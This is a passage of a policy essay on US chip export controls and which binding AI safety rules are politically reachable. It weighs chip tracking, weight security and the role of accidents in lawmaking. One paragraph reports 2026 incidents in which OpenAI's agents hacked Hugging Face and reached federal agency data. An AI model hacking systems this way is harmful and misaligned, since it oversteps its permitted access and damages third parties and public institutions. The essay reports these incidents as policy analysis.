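US controls on computer exports after the Cold War give some idea of which binding rules on AI are politically reachable. Western governments dissolved their joint committee on exports to the Soviet bloc in 1994, but the United States kept requiring licences to export powerful computers and mostly just raised the thresholds. In 1996, exporting a computer to a civilian buyer in a country such as Russia or China required a licence if the machine could perform more than 7,000 million theoretical operations a second. By 2002 the limit was 190,000 million, about 27 times as high. Computers had become much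 faster by then, so part of the increase only kept up with the technology.

The controls on military buyers and the Entity List would probably last longest, because the military controls never depended on a close race and BIS also uses the Entity List for Russia, Iran and weapons programmes in other countries. The presumption of denial for ordinary Chinese companies would be harder to defend, and Nvidia and ASML would press to get their customers back. The licence requirement for Malaysia would have little purpose left, since it exists to stop chips from reaching China. Location checks might remain in place out of habit if manufacturers had already built them into every chip.

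Officials might also keep all the controls, crediting them for the US lead and fearing that China would recover without them. Jake Sullivan's 2022 goal of the largest possible lead sets no point at which the United States could stop.

If China were five years behind, a one-month delay for safety tests would use up less than 2 per cent of the US lead, and nobody could plausibly say it would hand the race to Beijing. This would make domestic reporting and testing rules more politically reachable, just as chip controls became less so. But companies would still oppose delays because of their American competitors, and they might find another rival to point to. A weaker rivalry with China also would not create an agency with the power to enforce a safety rule.

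### Whether a reachable rule is worth pursuing

Some AI safety advocates might conclude that they should support chip tracking and customer checks because those are the rules they can get. The best argument for this is that governments could later use the same tools at home.

A chip registry would let a regulator find the sites that can train a frontier model. Usage records would show which customer had the chips and for how long. BIS also has staff who understand chip specifications and can investigate shell companies, and a new safety agency would need years to build those skills.

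Governments often find new uses for records once the law requires someone to keep them, and banking is a precedent. Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 partly because Americans were hiding money in secret foreign accounts. Banks now check the identities of ordinary domestic customers, and officials use the records to investigate many kinds of crime.

The opposing view is that export-control tools will not be extended to domestic AI development. The 2018 export control act covers exports and certain dealings with foreigners, not a developer training its own model in Texas. It also restricts how BIS may share information from exporters. The Chip Security Act would track exported chips, so the registry would leave out the data centres that matter most for American safety. Even the November 2026 rule exempts American-owned buyers in the five newly covered countries. BIS also never finished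 its reporting rule for American developers.

Supporting chip tracking could also make domestic rules harder to pass. The argument that tracking is essential because America must win the AI race is also a reason to reject anything that slows American developers. Some supporters of chip tracking want those developers to go faster, and would probably withdraw their support if tracking were used to regulate American companies. But a politician can support both chip controls and domestic regulation, as Senator Elizabeth Warren does.

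The evidence so far favours sceptics who doubt that chip controls will lead to binding rules on American developers. In four years of controls, no American agency has used the resulting data or powers to enforce a safety requirement on a domestic developer. Banking is an encouraging precedent, but the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 applied to American banks and their domestic customers from the start. Chip tracking would have to be extended from exports to domestic use, a legal step the banking rules did not require.

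Some of the politically reachable proposals are more worth pursuing than others. Security standards for model weights would help protect against foreign thieves and against criminals who want a model without its safeguards. They place the duty on frontier AI developers, so lawmakers would not need to extend them to domestic companies later. Chip location checks are more reachable but would do little about an accident in an American laboratory. An advocate who cares mainly about such accidents should probably put more effort into weight security, and support chip tracking only if the law at least allows a registry to include domestic chips.

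Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the Megaspeed case illustrated the risks of leaving export-control enforcement to private companies. Nvidia had to judge whether a valuable customer was a front for China, and it kept selling until June 2025. A safety rule that lets developers judge their own models creates much the same conflict of interest. An AI rule modeled on the chip controls would share this weakness if the regulator had no inspectors of its own.

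### After a serious accident

All these judgements assume that politics stays roughly as it is, but a serious accident could change that quickly, as one did for American drug law. Congress had been considering a stricter law since 1933 without passing one. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people, many of them children. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, which is close to what a licence to deploy would require for AI models.

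The incidents of 2026 had a much weaker effect. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, and Nextgov reported in September that they had also reached Census Bureau and Securities and Exchange Commission data and tried to hack an Education Department website. Nobody died, and few voters would have noticed any damage. The White House responded in September with the voluntary accord, and California sued OpenAI. Senate negotiators produced their strongest draft after the July attack, although their talks had begun before it.

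Whether an accident made domestic safety rules more reachable would depend on who caused it. If foreign hackers caused it with a stolen American model, Congress would probably focus on protecting model weights from theft. If a Chinese model caused it, the likely response would be stricter chip controls. A mass-casualty accident at an American laboratory would do the most to make testing and licensing rules reachable, though the laboratory's competitors might still argue that Chinese developers would continue anyway.

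Legislators in a hurry also tend to use whatever text is available. The 1938 drug law grew out of a bill that had spent five years in Congress. The Senate draft that includes a power to block a release, Cantwell's principles and the FRONTIER Act could likewise become the basis for an AI law after an accident, even if none of them can pass before one.
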